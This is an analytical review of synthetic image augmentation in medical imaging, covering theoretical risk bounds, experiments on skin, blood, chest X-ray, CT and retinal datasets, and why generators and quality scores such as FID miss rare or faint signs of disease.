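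They tested this on brain scans from people with multiple sclerosis. A network learned to outline lesions from 100 real scans plus between 0.25 and 8 times as many synthetic ones. A moderate amount of synthetic data lowered the error and a large amount raised it, while adding real scans lowered it steadily. The theory predicted a best ratio of 1.96 synthetic images per real one, close to the observed 2. However, the predicted ratio fell to 0.12 when they rescaled the images' brightness, so a hospital can't yet use the formula to decide how much to generate. Their generator had trained on scans that the lesion-outlining network never saw, so part of the gain may come from new information in those scans.

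### Kua and Song's bound

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, studied the eye clinic's situation, in which the generator sees nothing beyond the classifier's own training set. Let P be the distribution of real labelled images and G the distribution of generated ones. If the developer adds α synthetic images for every real one, the training set follows the mixture

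P_α = (1 / (1 + α)) × P + (α / (1 + α)) × G

For the clinic's diseased retinas, α is 99.

The total variation distance measures how far apart P and G are:

d_TV(P, G) = the largest value of |P(A) − G(A)| over all sets of images A

A could be the set of retinas with at least one microaneurysm. If 70% of real diseased retinas have one but only 40% of generated ones do, the distance is at least 0.3. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap.

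R_P(f), the risk of a classifier f, is its average loss on images from P. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. With M as the largest possible loss, Kua and Song use the inequality

|R_P(f) − R_G(f)| ≤ M × d_TV(P, G)

For error rates, M is 1. If A is the set of images that f gets wrong, then f's error rate is P(A) on real images and G(A) on generated ones. These rates cannot differ by more than the distance, which is the largest difference between P and G over all sets. So if the distance is small, a classifier that does well on a generator's images will do almost as well on patients.

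The excess risk of a classifier is how far its risk lies above that of the best classifier of the same type. Kua and Song's bound on it has several terms, and two of them describe the main trade-off:

cost of mismatch: (2α / (1 + α)) × M × d_TV(P, G)

sampling term: M × √(log(1/δ) / ((1 + α) × n))

Here n is the number of real images and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Adding synthetic images lowers the sampling term towards zero but raises the mismatch term towards 2M × d_TV. The other terms cover the classifier's error on its training set and how much the classifier and generator would change if one training image were changed.

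The saving is at most of the order of 1/√n, so the bound improves only if the distance between P and G is small compared with that. Since 1/√n is 0.14 with 50 real images and 0.014 with 5,000, a large hospital needs a much more accurate generator than a small clinic to lower its bound. The bound extends one in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (Zheng, Wu and Li, 2023), which found that GANs do not meet this condition but can still give a constant-factor improvement when the training set is small and the classifier badly overfits. In its experiments, GAN images helped a classifier trained without classical augmentation, but helped little or did harm with it.

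Kua and Song also cap the possible gain. Writing Err(0) for the risk of the classifier trained on real images alone, Err(α) for the one trained on the mixture and R* for the best of that type,

Err(0) − Err(α) ≤ Err(0) − R*

The right-hand side is the excess risk of the real-only classifier. If that classifier has a 15% error rate and the best network of the same design would have 10%, synthetic data can improve it by at most five percentage points. This limit is nearly true by definition and also applies to extra real images, but it explains why a developer with an already accurate classifier should expect little improvement. Nobody knows R* for a real task, but the gain can't exceed the classifier's own error rate, so a classifier with 3% errors can improve by at most three points.

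For deep networks, bounds like this one are usually far too loose to give useful numbers, and Kua and Song use theirs only to interpret trends.

### What happened in the experiments

Kua and Song used four standard benchmarks of everyday objects, handwritten digits or clothing, and two medical datasets, DermaMNIST (seven kinds of skin lesion) and BloodMNIST (eight kinds of blood cell). They trained four generators on each dataset: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which makes blurrier images, and three more accurate models that turn noise into images step by step. They then trained four classifier designs from scratch, adding between 0.2 and 8 synthetic images per real one. For comparison, they also added the same numbers of classically augmented copies.

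DermaMNIST has 6,306 training images. The most common class makes up 67% of them, and the rarest has 72 images. The table shows the percentage of test images that each classifier labelled correctly after training with eight added images for every real one.

| Classifier | Real only | VAE | Diffusion | Score-based | Flow matching | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
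| ViT | 77.6 | 78.0 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 78.4 |
| Swin-T | 77.3 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 74.1 | 73.1 | 69.3 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 74.9 |

Classical augmentation raised accuracy for all four classifiers, and the diffusion model lowered it for all four. The best result came from the score-based model's synthetic images, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy by about 4.5 points but made the other three classifiers worse.

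These numbers are weak evidence about rare disease. Kua and Song added the same number of images to each class, so at this setting the rarest class had about 7,200 synthetic images, or 100 for every real one. But they report only overall accuracy, and a classifier that always predicted the most common class would score 66.9%. If the rarest class makes up the same share of the 2,005 test images as of the training set, it has about 23 of them. Misclassifying all 23 would lower overall accuracy by 1.1 points, less than the largest standard deviation between repeated runs (1.8), so accuracy on this class could have risen or fallen sharply without a clear change in the table.

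Balancing the classes also cut the most common class from 67% of the training set to about 20%, which could itself lower overall accuracy. But classical augmentation balanced the classes in the same way and still helped, so rebalancing alone does not explain why the diffusion model's samples lowered performance.

On BloodMNIST, where the classes are closer in size, flow matching raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy from 97.0% to 98.2%, cutting its mistakes on the 3,421 test images from about 104 to 62, which classical augmentation did not match. The largest gain was on a 100-class benchmark of everyday objects, where ConvNeXt-V2 rose from 41.9% to 66.4%. Part of this gain probably comes from longer training, since a training set nine times as large meant nine times as many steps. Kua and Song found that classical augmentation achieved most of the largest gains when it had the same number of steps.

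They estimated the distance between P and G by using their inequality in reverse. If a classifier's error rate is 30% on real test images and 5% on generated ones, the two distributions must be at least 0.25 apart. The largest such gap for each of the four generators ranged from 0.21 to 0.40 on DermaMNIST and from 0.01 to 0.12 on BloodMNIST. On five of the six datasets, generators with a larger gap tended to help less. The evidence for this pattern is moderate, because they trained each generator only once per dataset and used some of the same test errors to calculate both the gap and the gain.

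Scarce data also made the generators worse. When the diffusion model trained on a fifth of the images in the 100-class benchmark, its gap rose from 0.17 to 0.50. It also trained for fewer steps, which may explain part of the increase.

### Why an average guarantee does not protect a rare subtype

Suppose a fraction q of real cases show a rare form of a disease and the rest show common forms:

P = (1 − q) × P_common + q × P_rare

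Suppose also that the generator reproduces the common forms perfectly and never produces the rare one, so that G = P_common. Then for any set of images A,

P(A) − G(A) = q × (P_rare(A) − P_common(A))

The bracket is at most 1, and it equals 1 when A is the set of all images that show the rare form, so d_TV(P, G) = q. If the rare form makes up 0.1% of cases, the distance is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the usual standards this generator is excellent, yet none of its images shows the rare form.

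The guarantee for the classifier is just as weak. By Kua and Song's inequality, its error rate on patients can exceed its error rate on the generator's images by at most 0.1 percentage points. Suppose it misclassifies 5% of patients with the common forms and misses every patient with the rare one. Its overall error rate is then 0.999 × 5% + 0.001 × 100%, or about 5.1%, which is within that limit. In a programme that sees 100,000 people with the disease, the software would miss all 100 who have the rare form.

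A bound on the error rate for the rare form alone would have to divide the distance by q. When both are 0.001, the bound is 1, which allows any error rate. To be sure that the generator produces the rare form at all, a developer would need to show that the distance is below 0.001, which is not possible with a dataset of ordinary size. On DermaMNIST, the standard error of a measured error rate was up to 0.011, eleven times that distance.

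Augmentation keeps the real rare cases but makes them a smaller share of the dataset. In a dataset the size of DermaMNIST, a disease form with a 0.1% share would have about six images. Adding eight synthetic images for each real one would leave those six among 56,754 images.

Using a different distance does not solve the problem. Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, derive a similar bound from the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the generated examples to turn them into the real ones. In their bound, adding synthetic data changes a classifier's risk by at most

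α × L × (sum over classes of class share × Wasserstein distance for that class)

where α is now the synthetic fraction of the training set and L limits how quickly the loss can change from one image to a similar one. Suppose a disease has a common class with a 99.9% share and a rare class with 0.1%, and the generator is 100 times worse on the rare class. The sum is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100, or about 1.1, compared with 1.0 if both classes were equally good. A hundredfold failure on the rare class loosens the guarantee by a tenth.

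Abeykoon and colleagues recommend reporting the distance for each class separately, which would expose this failure. But a hidden subtype has no label of its own, so the distance for pneumothorax as a whole would not show that cases without a chest drain were missing.

The derivation shows that a generator can lose a rare form and still meet its average guarantee, but not how often that happens. Kua and Song cite an earlier study of everyday pictures that traced the limited value of generated images to rare forms the generators left out.

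### Information from outside the dataset

All of these limits on information assume that the generator learns only from D. If it also has some outside source E, such as other patients' scans or the laws of physics, the term that was zero in Li and colleagues' proof no longer has to be:

I(X; D, E) = I(X; D) + I(X; E | D)

The last term is what E reveals about the disease that D does not, and it can be large. Suppose a hospital has three patients with a rare form of lung disease, and a generator was trained at another hospital on a million chest X-rays, including 100 cases of that disease. Its images could be used to train the first hospital's classifier on variations that none of the three local patients had. If privacy rules prevent the other hospital from sharing the X-rays, a generator could be the only practical way to pass the information on, which is the strongest theoretical case for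 synthetic data.

Shidani and colleagues tested a version of it by training a lesion-outlining network on multiple sclerosis scans from one research organisation and testing it on scans from another, whose images look different. Adding synthetic scans from a generator trained on the second organisation's data clearly improved the results. When they deliberately made the synthetic scans noisier, additional real scans from the first organisation helped more than the synthetic ones. The generator's outside information was about the same disease and came from the same kind of scans as those in the test.

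Many published gains from synthetic data are hard to interpret because the generator was pretrained on outside data. Influential studies of everyday images often use text-to-image models trained on enormous internet collections. If a classifier improves, the benefit may come from the generated images themselves or from knowledge in the collection. Kua and Song cite two studies in which real images retrieved from the same collection matched or beat the synthetic ones. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) notes that several teams doubt whether synthetic data have any advantage over using more of the generator's own training data. A fair test would train or pretrain the classifier on the outside images, then check whether the generator adds anything. If the outside images are private, a developer cannot run that test, but the gain is useful whatever its source.

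Synthetic data can also add knowledge without extra patients. Dale and colleagues give the example of synthetic data built from the physics of MRI, which steer a network towards physically possible reconstructions. A simulator could draw a fracture at an angle not seen in any patient in the dataset, because its designer knows how bone absorbs X-rays. It would still leave out any form of the disease its designer did not know about.

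Even classical augmentation uses outside knowledge. A person who flips a retinal photograph knows that the mirror image is still a plausible eye with the same disease, whereas a generator has to infer such facts from its examples. This may be one reason why classical augmentation competes so well with generators trained only on the original dataset.

A specialist who checks generated images also adds information, because she draws on years of seeing other patients. If she discards "diseased" retinas that show no microaneurysms, she corrects the labels and proportions in the dataset. But she can only choose among the images the generator makes, so she cannot restore a form of the disease that it never produces. A filtering classifier trained on the same photographs as the generator adds no information.

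Before accepting a claim that a pretrained generator solves the shortage of rare cases, a hospital should therefore ask what the outside training data contained. A generator can learn about edges, textures and lighting from photographs of everyday objects, but not about microaneurysms. Scans of other diseases can help it vary the surroundings, as in the endoscopy study that started from one rare lesion, but the rare forms of a disease can come only from patients who have it or from a reliable model of how it looks. Dale and colleagues' point about sample size also applies here. The relevant number is how many people with that form of the disease were in the generator's training data, and it matters whether the hospital's own patients were among them. Huang and colleagues warn that a generator used for cases unlike those it trained on can be "confidently wrong".

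## Measurements: what generated medical images leave out

Theory explains how a generator could lose rare or faint signs of disease, but researchers have to examine generated images to find out how often current generators lose them. They can compare the images with real ones in a feature space, or have a lesion detector or a specialist look for the signs.

### Chest X-rays, disease by disease

In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) compared eleven models that generate chest X-rays from text. They trained nine on the same 237,388 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a research collection of hospital X-rays with radiologists' reports, and used the other two, which could already generate X-rays, without further training. They computed FID and related measures using features from a network pretrained on 838,000 X-rays. Their FIDs can't be compared with the 9.3 for the London retinas, which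 was computed with a different feature network.

The best model was Sana, a fairly small generator designed for everyday pictures, with an overall FID of 54.2. Its precision, the share of generated images that fall close to a real one, was 0.67, and its recall, the share of real images that fall close to a generated one, was 0.61. Coverage was 0.55, so 45% of the spheres around real X-rays contained no generated image. A perfect generator would leave about 3% of the spheres empty if each sphere reaches to the fifth-nearest real neighbour and there are as many generated images as real ones. A sphere is then empty only when the five images closest to its centre are all real, which has a probability of about (½)⁵.

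Most of the other models covered much less. The four older versions of Stable Diffusion, which many earlier X-ray studies used, had coverage between 0.04 and 0.26. LLM-CXR, a model designed for X-rays, had the highest precision, 0.78, and a recall of 0.04, meaning its images looked real but came from a narrow range.

Each model's results also varied widely by disease. Sana's FID ranged from 44.6 for "No Finding", the label for a healthy X-ray, to 199.5 for "Pleural Other", a catch-all for abnormalities of the lung's lining other than fluid. The table compares some of Sana's results with those of Flux.1-Dev, a model twenty times its size with an overall FID of 122.4.

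| Label | Training X-rays | FID, Sana | FID, Flux.1-Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 78,939 | 44.6 | 100.6 |
| Support devices | 71,537 | 46.5 | 127.0 |
| Pleural effusion | 56,433 | 49.8 | 137.7 |
| Oedema | 28,601 | 67.8 | 152.9 |
| Pneumonia | 16,832 | 99.5 | 156.6 |
| Pneumothorax | 10,971 | 142.0 | 190.9 |
| Fracture | 4,671 | 172.3 | 191.0 |
| Pleural Other | 2,024 | 199.5 | 221.2 |

Dutt and colleagues report a correlation of 0.947 between how common a disease is in the training data and how well the models generate it. They conclude that current models mainly reproduce the largest groups of patients and fail on the rest.

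### How much of the correlation survives

The more common diseases have better (lower) FID scores. In the main text, they describe this as a positive correlation between frequency and FID, which would mean the opposite. According to the appendix, they correlated two rankings, one starting with the most common disease and the other with the lowest FID.

The rank correlation is, if anything, too low, because the per-disease results for two of the Stable Diffusion versions seem to be shifted into the wrong columns. Version 1.5, for example, has an FID of 123 for lung lesions and 256 for lung opacity, while the nearly identical version 1.4 has 226 and 129. Without those two rows, the correlation rises to 0.996.

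That is suspiciously close to perfect. It would mean that hardly anything except frequency affects how well a disease comes out, neither the size of its signs nor how much they vary between patients. A simpler explanation is that FID itself depends on the number of images. Suppose a generator were perfect, and someone compared n of its images with n real ones. The averages of the two sets would still differ by chance, and the first term of the FID formula would come to about

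2 × Tr(Σ) / n

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the features. The second term grows as well, because a handful of images can show variation in only a few of the hundreds of directions in the feature space. Dutt and colleagues had 5,034 test X-rays. If diseases are as common there as in the training data, "No Finding" has about 1,670 of them and "Pleural Other" about 43, and the chance term is 39 times as large for the rare label.

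The paper reports no step to equalise class sizes. It argues that its measures are stable for small datasets because the feature network is fixed, but the formula still depends on sample size. Sana's and Flux's scores look consistent with a sample-size effect. Flux's FID is more than double Sana's on "No Finding" but only 11% higher on "Pleural Other". Seven models with overall FIDs between 54 and 122 all score between 199 and 221 on "Pleural Other". A shortage of images could keep scores high even for the better generators, but the scores would look the same if all seven models failed equally badly on that label.

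There are easy ways to check whether a rare disease's higher FID is due to its small number of images. *Evaluating the Quality and Diversity of DCGAN-based Generatively Synthesized Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (Dragan, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compared FIDs between grades of retinopathy using 708 training photographs from each, the number available for the rarest grade. Another option is to split the real images of each disease in half and report the FID between the halves, which shows how much of the score is due to chance. A third is Kernel Inception Distance, a similar measure whose standard estimate does not rise on average as the sample shrinks. Dutt and colleagues say that their software calculates it for each disease, but they tabulate only FID.

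So the 0.947 is weak evidence that rarity makes generated images worse. Comparisons between models on the same disease are more reliable because every model is measured against the same real images.

*GRASP* (Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz, 2025) is a study of that kind and gives firmer support. The team adapted Flux to 87,493 X-rays, 61% of them healthy, from a version of the same collection that keeps one label per image. With ordinary training, the generated images of rare diseases lost both realism and variety. The team traced this to how training adjusts the network's weights. Images of common and rare diseases pull the weights in different directions, and the average adjustment mostly follows the common diseases.

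Their remedy freezes the original network and adds four small sets of weights. One set learns only from healthy X-rays, and each of the others learns only from its own group of diseases. This raised coverage of the rare classes by up to 44% compared with the alternatives and cut the overall FID by up to 80%. Class size can't explain these gains, since the competing methods trained on the same images, so ordinary training must have been leaving out variety that the data contained. Assigning the diseases to groups at random worked about as well, provided every group had enough images. The benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the influence of common diseases on rare ones during training, rather than from any medical knowledge in the grouping.

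The size of the loss for a typical generator remains unclear. Some apparently good coverage may also be copying, as in the experiment with planted marks. Dutt and colleagues generated ten images from each of 2,000 training captions. For 442 captions (22%), a network trained to recognise patients matched at least one of Sana's images to the original patient with high confidence. The risk was higher for diseased X-rays than for healthy ones.

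None of these figures directly measures the loss of faint signs. For X-rays, the evidence on faint signs comes from inspecting the generated images by eye. Dutt and colleagues observed that all the generators kept the shape and position of the heart, ribs and lungs but smoothed away the grain of the bones and the finest branches of the lung's vessels, which gave the worst images a waxy look. *CRAFT* (2026), which fine-tunes an X-ray generator towards clinically correct output, describes a generated image that was meant to show an enlarged heart. The heart's outline was plausibly wide, but its borders were too indistinct for a confident diagnosis. This is one of three failures chosen to illustrate types of error, so it does not show how common they are.

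### Lung nodules that never appeared

Lung nodules allow a much stricter test because a developer can tell the generator exactly where to put one. In *NodMAISI*, Tushar, Samei and colleagues (2025) did this with MAISI-v2, an existing model that generates CT scans from a map of the patient's organs and nodules. They mapped each real scan in their test sets and had the model generate a synthetic scan with the same anatomy and nodule. They then ran one nodule detector, trained on real scans, on both the real and the synthetic scans.

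They repeated the test with their own model, NodMAISI. The table shows how many nodules the detector found in two collections. IMD-CT has one nodule per patient, most of them large. DLCS24 comes from lung cancer screening at Duke University.

| Collection | Nodule diameter | Real scans | MAISI-v2 | NodMAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMD-CT | under 10 mm | 43 of 43 | 2 of 43 | 30 of 43 |
| IMD-CT | 10 to 20 mm | 88 of 90 | 45 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
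| IMD-CT | 20 mm or more | 60 of 62 | 55 of 62 | 57 of 62 |
| DLCS24 | under 10 mm | 248 of 256 | 63 of 256 | 217 of 256 |
| DLCS24 | 10 to 20 mm | 27 of 29 | 27 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| DLCS24 | 20 mm or more | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

MAISI-v2 generated most of the large nodules but left out most of the small ones. The detector could in principle have missed nodules that were present but looked odd, but in the examples Tushar and colleagues show, the nodule is absent or nearly so. This is the clearest measurement of a subtle feature disappearing. Rarity in patients does not explain the loss, since 87% of the test nodules in the screening collection were under 10 millimetres. The FIDs do not reflect the loss either. On DLCS24, MAISI-v2 scored 2.32 and NodMAISI 2.27, while FIDs between real scans from different collections range from 0.75 to 5.13.

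To make the repair, Tushar and colleagues left MAISI-v2's autoencoder and main network unchanged. They trained only an added branch that feeds in the map, using scans from thousands of patients with marked nodules and weighting errors on nodules 100 times as heavily as other errors. Detection of the smallest nodules rose from 2 to 30 of 43, so the autoencoder's compression can't have been the main reason they were missing. It may still account for some of the 13 that remained undetected with NodMAISI.

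The nodules that did appear may be too easy to see. When the team set the detector strictly enough to raise only one false alarm per eight scans, it found 15% of the real nodules under 10 millimetres in DLCS24 and 36% of NodMAISI's versions of them. At this setting, it found a larger share of the generated nodules in five of the six size groups. The generator may make faint nodules more distinct than they are in patients. Or generated lungs may contain fewer of the vessel crossings and scars that a detector mistakes for nodules, which would let it run at a more lenient threshold for the same number of false alarms. In either case, a classifier trained on such scans would learn from easier cases than those in the clinic.

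### Retinas

The London study's problem with mild retinopathy had appeared before. In *DR-GAN*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a GAN that generates retinal photographs from maps of the blood vessels, optic disc and lesions, together with a severity grade from 0 to 4. Three ophthalmologists who graded 500 of the images agreed with the requested grade in 85.3% of cases, a good result for its time. But the failures included images requested as grade 1, the mildest form of the disease, that contained no microaneurysms.

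Zhou and colleagues attributed the missing lesions to the labels in their training data. Some real photographs labeled grade 1 show no lesions, so a generator that sometimes omits lesions may be reproducing the dataset correctly. The same could be true of the London images. To rule this out, the graders would have to examine real photographs labeled mild, mixed in with the generated ones, and report how often they see no lesions in the real ones.

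The lesion maps used to train the GAN were a second weak point. They came from another network, which was much worse at finding microaneurysms than larger lesions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.41 for microaneurysms and 0.80 for hard exudates, the bright fatty deposits that appear later. Many microaneurysms were therefore probably missing from the maps.

The team could not get the model to draw two rare signs, new blood vessels and the abnormal small vessels that often precede them, because too few real photographs showed either. Grade 4 is called proliferative retinopathy after the growth of new vessels, but the 10,000 generated grade-4 images represented it with laser scars and membranes, which also occur at that stage.

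Newer generators seem to do better, by their developers' account. Schmidt et al. (2026), in *Ordinal Diffusion Models for Color Fundus Images*, trained a diffusion model that treats the grades as steps on one scale. They report sparse microaneurysms in the mild images and a different arrangement of vessels and lesions in each image. They describe these features but don't count them, so their report can't be compared directly with the London graders' impressions.

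The FIDs that Schmidt et al. report for each grade don't closely track rarity. In the version without the new method or any guide to the eye's structure, the FID was 63 for proliferative disease but only 16, the best of all five grades, for severe disease. In the largest public collection, according to Dragan and colleagues, these two grades are about equally rare, with 1,914 and 2,087 images out of 88,702. If the proportions were similar in the data that Schmidt et al. used, something other than scarcity made proliferative disease hard to generate, perhaps the many forms it takes. The mild grade scored between 12 and 23 across all versions, about the same as healthy eyes. These scores are weak evidence that the generated images show mild disease, because a mild image without its few dots is a healthy image and would have nearly the same features.

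Generated images can also include small lesions but lose some of their detail. *FundusGAN* (2025) reports better FIDs than earlier GANs, but also slightly blurred edges on the tiniest lesions in some images.

### Skin and tissue, judged by specialists

Studies of skin and tissue images rely more on expert opinion, and their results are mixed. *Doctor Approved* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that diffusion models trained on small sets of skin photographs often produce medically inaccurate images. Guiding the model with expert knowledge and AI feedback brought its images closer to what dermatologists judged correct.

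More favourably, *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reports that board-certified dermatologists told generated melanomas from real ones with 66.5% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. A separate, pre-trained classifier also recognised the generated images as melanoma. *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025) describes a pathologist's blinded review of 120 images, half of them generated. The pathologist said the two types "were indistinguishable even for me" and that the generated ones tended to be of equal or higher quality.

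This is good evidence of fidelity, and it counts against the claim that generated images are generally crude, but it is very weak evidence about coverage. A generator that produced only textbook melanomas would fool dermatologists and satisfy the classifier, and might do so more easily than one that also produced the odd, pale or early lesions that doctors miss. The generated images could likewise have looked better to the pathologist because the generator left out the awkward fields of tissue that real slides contain.

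The samples are also too small to reveal a missing form. If a tissue pattern appears in 2% of real images and a perfect generator reproduces it at that rate, the chance that none of 60 generated images shows it is 0.98⁶⁰, or 30%. Its absence would therefore be weak evidence that a generator had lost it. To be 95% sure that a generator produces a given form in fewer than 1% of its images, a specialist would have to check about 300 images and find no examples. For a threshold of 0.1%, it would take about 3,000 images.

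### Tumours removed and added

The oldest of these measurements comes from *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018). The paper studied image translation, in which a model converts one kind of scan into another, in this case a FLAIR MRI image of the brain into a T1 image. The scans were simulated, so the researchers knew the correct T1 image in every case.

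Researchers trained CycleGAN models to turn FLAIR brain images into T1 images. Half of the FLAIR training images showed a tumour, while the share of T1 training images with tumours varied from 0% to 100% across eleven levels. CycleGAN's training uses a discriminator, which favours output that resembles the T1 set as a whole. As a result, the model erased patients' tumours when no T1 training images contained them, and added tumours to healthy brains when all of them did. On 300 held-out images, a separate classifier found tumours in more of the generated images as the share in the T1 set rose. That classifier was only 80% accurate, but the erased and added tumours are also clearly visible in the published images.

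Two other designs, trained on matched pairs of FLAIR and T1 images, changed the diagnosis less. The most stable one had no discriminator and minimised the error at each pixel. It failed badly only when its training images contained no tumours.

Cohen and colleagues called their example a caricature. They warned doctors against reading translated images but said they did not mean to discourage using them to train classifiers. The result still matters for training, because a translated scan normally keeps the original's label. If translation erases a tumour, the scan shows a healthy-looking brain but is still labelled as having a tumour.

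### From a missing sign to a missed patient

An audit of generated images can show that a sign is absent or too rare, if the auditors know what to look for and examine enough images. Such a gap doesn't necessarily make a classifier worse when the generated images are added to real ones, because the real examples stay in the training set. Sana had its worst FID on "Pleural Other", yet adding its X-rays to real ones raised a classifier's AUROC for that label from 0.74 to 0.77.

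In a clearer example, Tushar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell cancerous lung nodules from harmless ones, using a tenth of a large screening collection. The AUROC on an outside test set, LUNA16, was 0.59. Adding MAISI-v2's synthetic scans to the training data raised it to 0.77, even though MAISI-v2 had lost nearly all of the smallest nodules in one collection and three-quarters in the other. With NodMAISI's scans instead, it was 0.80. Classifiers trained on the whole collection reached 0.86 with or without synthetic scans.

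The team generated as many synthetic scans as there were scans in the full collection, using nodule maps from all its patients. The synthetic scans therefore carried information about the nine-tenths of the collection that the classifier otherwise never saw, which explains part of the gain. The AUROC also pools nodules of every size, so a classifier could improve this much by judging large nodules better while getting no better, or even worse, at those under 10 millimetres. The team did not report its results by size.

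## Tests of the quality checks: why the loss goes unnoticed

A developer who looked only at the FID and the AUROC in the lung-nodule experiment would have seen nothing wrong. The generator that dropped most of the small nodules had almost the same FID as the repaired one, and its scans still improved the classifier's AUROC. Many developers check only these two measures. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies, of which 101 reported an automated assessment of image quality and 50 included evidence from human readers, so at least nine had neither.

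### FID and similar scores

A quality score can be tested on images with a known fault. *M3-Score* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a GAN on simulated medical images whose statistical properties they knew exactly. The GAN's FID was favourable, yet its individual images did not have the right statistics. *M3-Score* also argues that a single number can't show whether the problem is a drift in brightness or a distorted shape, or which images to discard. Scores that compare an image with its original, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM), have also missed local errors in real clinical scans.

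Seyfarth and colleagues ran a much broader test on CT scans and chest X-rays, with 233 settings covering several kinds of failure at increasing severity. The failures included brightness shifts, incoherent anatomy, repeated images and mode dropping, in which some kinds of image disappear from the set. No score detected every failure. Mode dropping, the failure closest to losing a rare form of a disease, remained hard to detect in both types of image. When repeated images filled the set, recall and coverage generally reacted more slowly than a newer distance measure.

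The result also depended on which neural network supplied the features. Switching networks changed whether a score detected a failure, or how severe the failure had to be to be detected, in 105 of 279 CT comparisons and 107 of 176 X-ray comparisons. For X-rays, a network trained on everyday photographs was more sensitive to mode dropping than one trained on radiology images, so training on medical images does not always make a network the safer choice.

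*HistoFID* (2026) points out that FID can also rank two generators wrongly, because its small-sample bias differs between generators. The paper controls for this by comparing sets of matching size.

Reference values make an FID easier to interpret. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) reports each FID next to the distance between two batches of the same class and the distance between healthy and diseased batches. It counts generated images as a success if they are as far from healthy images as real diseased images are. However, a generator that added a strange texture to healthy scans could reach the same distance, so the developer also needs to measure how far the generated images are from real diseased ones. The reference values are most useful for warning that a feature may be too subtle for FID to detect. If two batches of healthy retinas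 are about as far apart as healthy retinas and retinas with a few microaneurysms, FID can't show whether the generator drew the microaneurysms.

### Do better scores mean better classifiers?

Even a perfect measure of resemblance would be of limited use if closer resemblance did not make the images better for training. In *The Beauty or the Beast*, an early test of this in medical imaging, Xing, Nan and colleagues (2023) trained three generators on tissue slides and on children's chest X-rays, added the output to the real training images and measured the change in a classifier's accuracy. The table shows the results, which for the X-rays come from images with the printed lettering cropped out.

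| Generator | FID, tissue | Accuracy change, tissue (points) | FID, X-rays | Accuracy change, X-rays (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VAE-2 | 201.9 | −5.7 | 81.6 | +1.6 |
| StyleGAN2 | 82.4 | +0.1 | 14.1 | +1.4 |
| Latent diffusion | 62.6 | +3.6 | 39.1 | +8.0 |

The generators with better FIDs helped more on tissue images, but the one with by far the best FID helped least on X-rays. Xing and colleagues conclude that fidelity does not correlate with usefulness, which is a strong conclusion to draw from three generators and two datasets. Their results do show that choosing a generator by FID would have worked well for tissue and badly for X-rays. Classical augmentation raised accuracy on tissue by 4.1 points, slightly more than the best generator did.

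The team cropped the X-rays because most of the normal ones had a letter R printed in about the same place, so a classifier could recognise healthy children by the letter. StyleGAN2 reproduced the letter accurately. When the team pretrained a classifier on StyleGAN2's images and then adjusted only its last layer on real ones, it scored 1.8 points higher than a classifier trained on real images. With the lettering cropped out, it scored 13.3 points lower. The diffusion model drew the letters badly, and the classifier pretrained on its images stayed within a point of the real-trained one both times. StyleGAN2's greater realism had made its result falsely good, and a test on uncropped X-rays could not reveal this.

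A larger study has since looked at the same question in radiomics, which turns a lesion on a scan into a list of numbers describing its size, shape and texture. The generators in such work produce new lists of numbers, not images. *Overcoming data scarcity in radiomics/radiogenomics using synthetic radiomic features* (Ahmadian, Bodalal and colleagues, 2024) had tested synthetic features on a single group of 386 people with colorectal cancer. *Quality metrics of synthetic radiomics data do not predict improvement under simulated external validation* (García-Hidalgo and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026) used 50 public datasets. According to OC Academy's summary, *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation*, the researchers ran three generators on the datasets, scored the output with five quality metrics and compared the scores with the change in the diagnostic model's performance.

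Across all the results, higher quality scores correlated moderately with better performance, but within the results of any single generator the correlation vanished. Assuming that a pattern between groups also holds inside each group is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose generator A scores around 0.9 on quality and usually improves the model by two points, while generator B scores around 0.6 and usually makes it two points worse. Quality and performance will then correlate across the combined results. But if they don't correlate within A's results, a hospital whose data from A scores 0.95 has no more reason to expect an improvement than one whose data scores 0.85.

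García-Hidalgo and colleagues also chose generators by their quality scores, and the resulting models did worse than models trained on real data alone. This is good evidence against using such scores to approve a synthetic dataset. It is less clear that the scores were a poor way to choose among the three generators, because if all three tended to lower performance, any choice would have done worse than real data alone. The study measured overall performance on numerical data, so it doesn't directly show whether the scores would miss the loss of a faint sign in an image.

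### Readers asked to tell real from fake

In a visual Turing test, specialists look at a mixture of real and generated images and try to tell them apart. Xing and colleagues gave this task to a clinician with five years' experience and a technician with one, who agreed on a joint answer for each image. Of the 12 tissue images from each generator, they recognized 10 from VQ-VAE-2 as generated, three from the diffusion model and one from StyleGAN2.

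StyleGAN2's tissue images were the most convincing, but they raised the classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 points. The generator had collapsed to a narrow range of images, with a recall of 0.21, compared with 0.43 for the diffusion model and 0.66 for the real training images. When the team averaged all of StyleGAN2's images of one tissue type, the result had clear edges, which happens only if many images share the same layout. Each image looked fine to the readers, who saw only two per tissue type.

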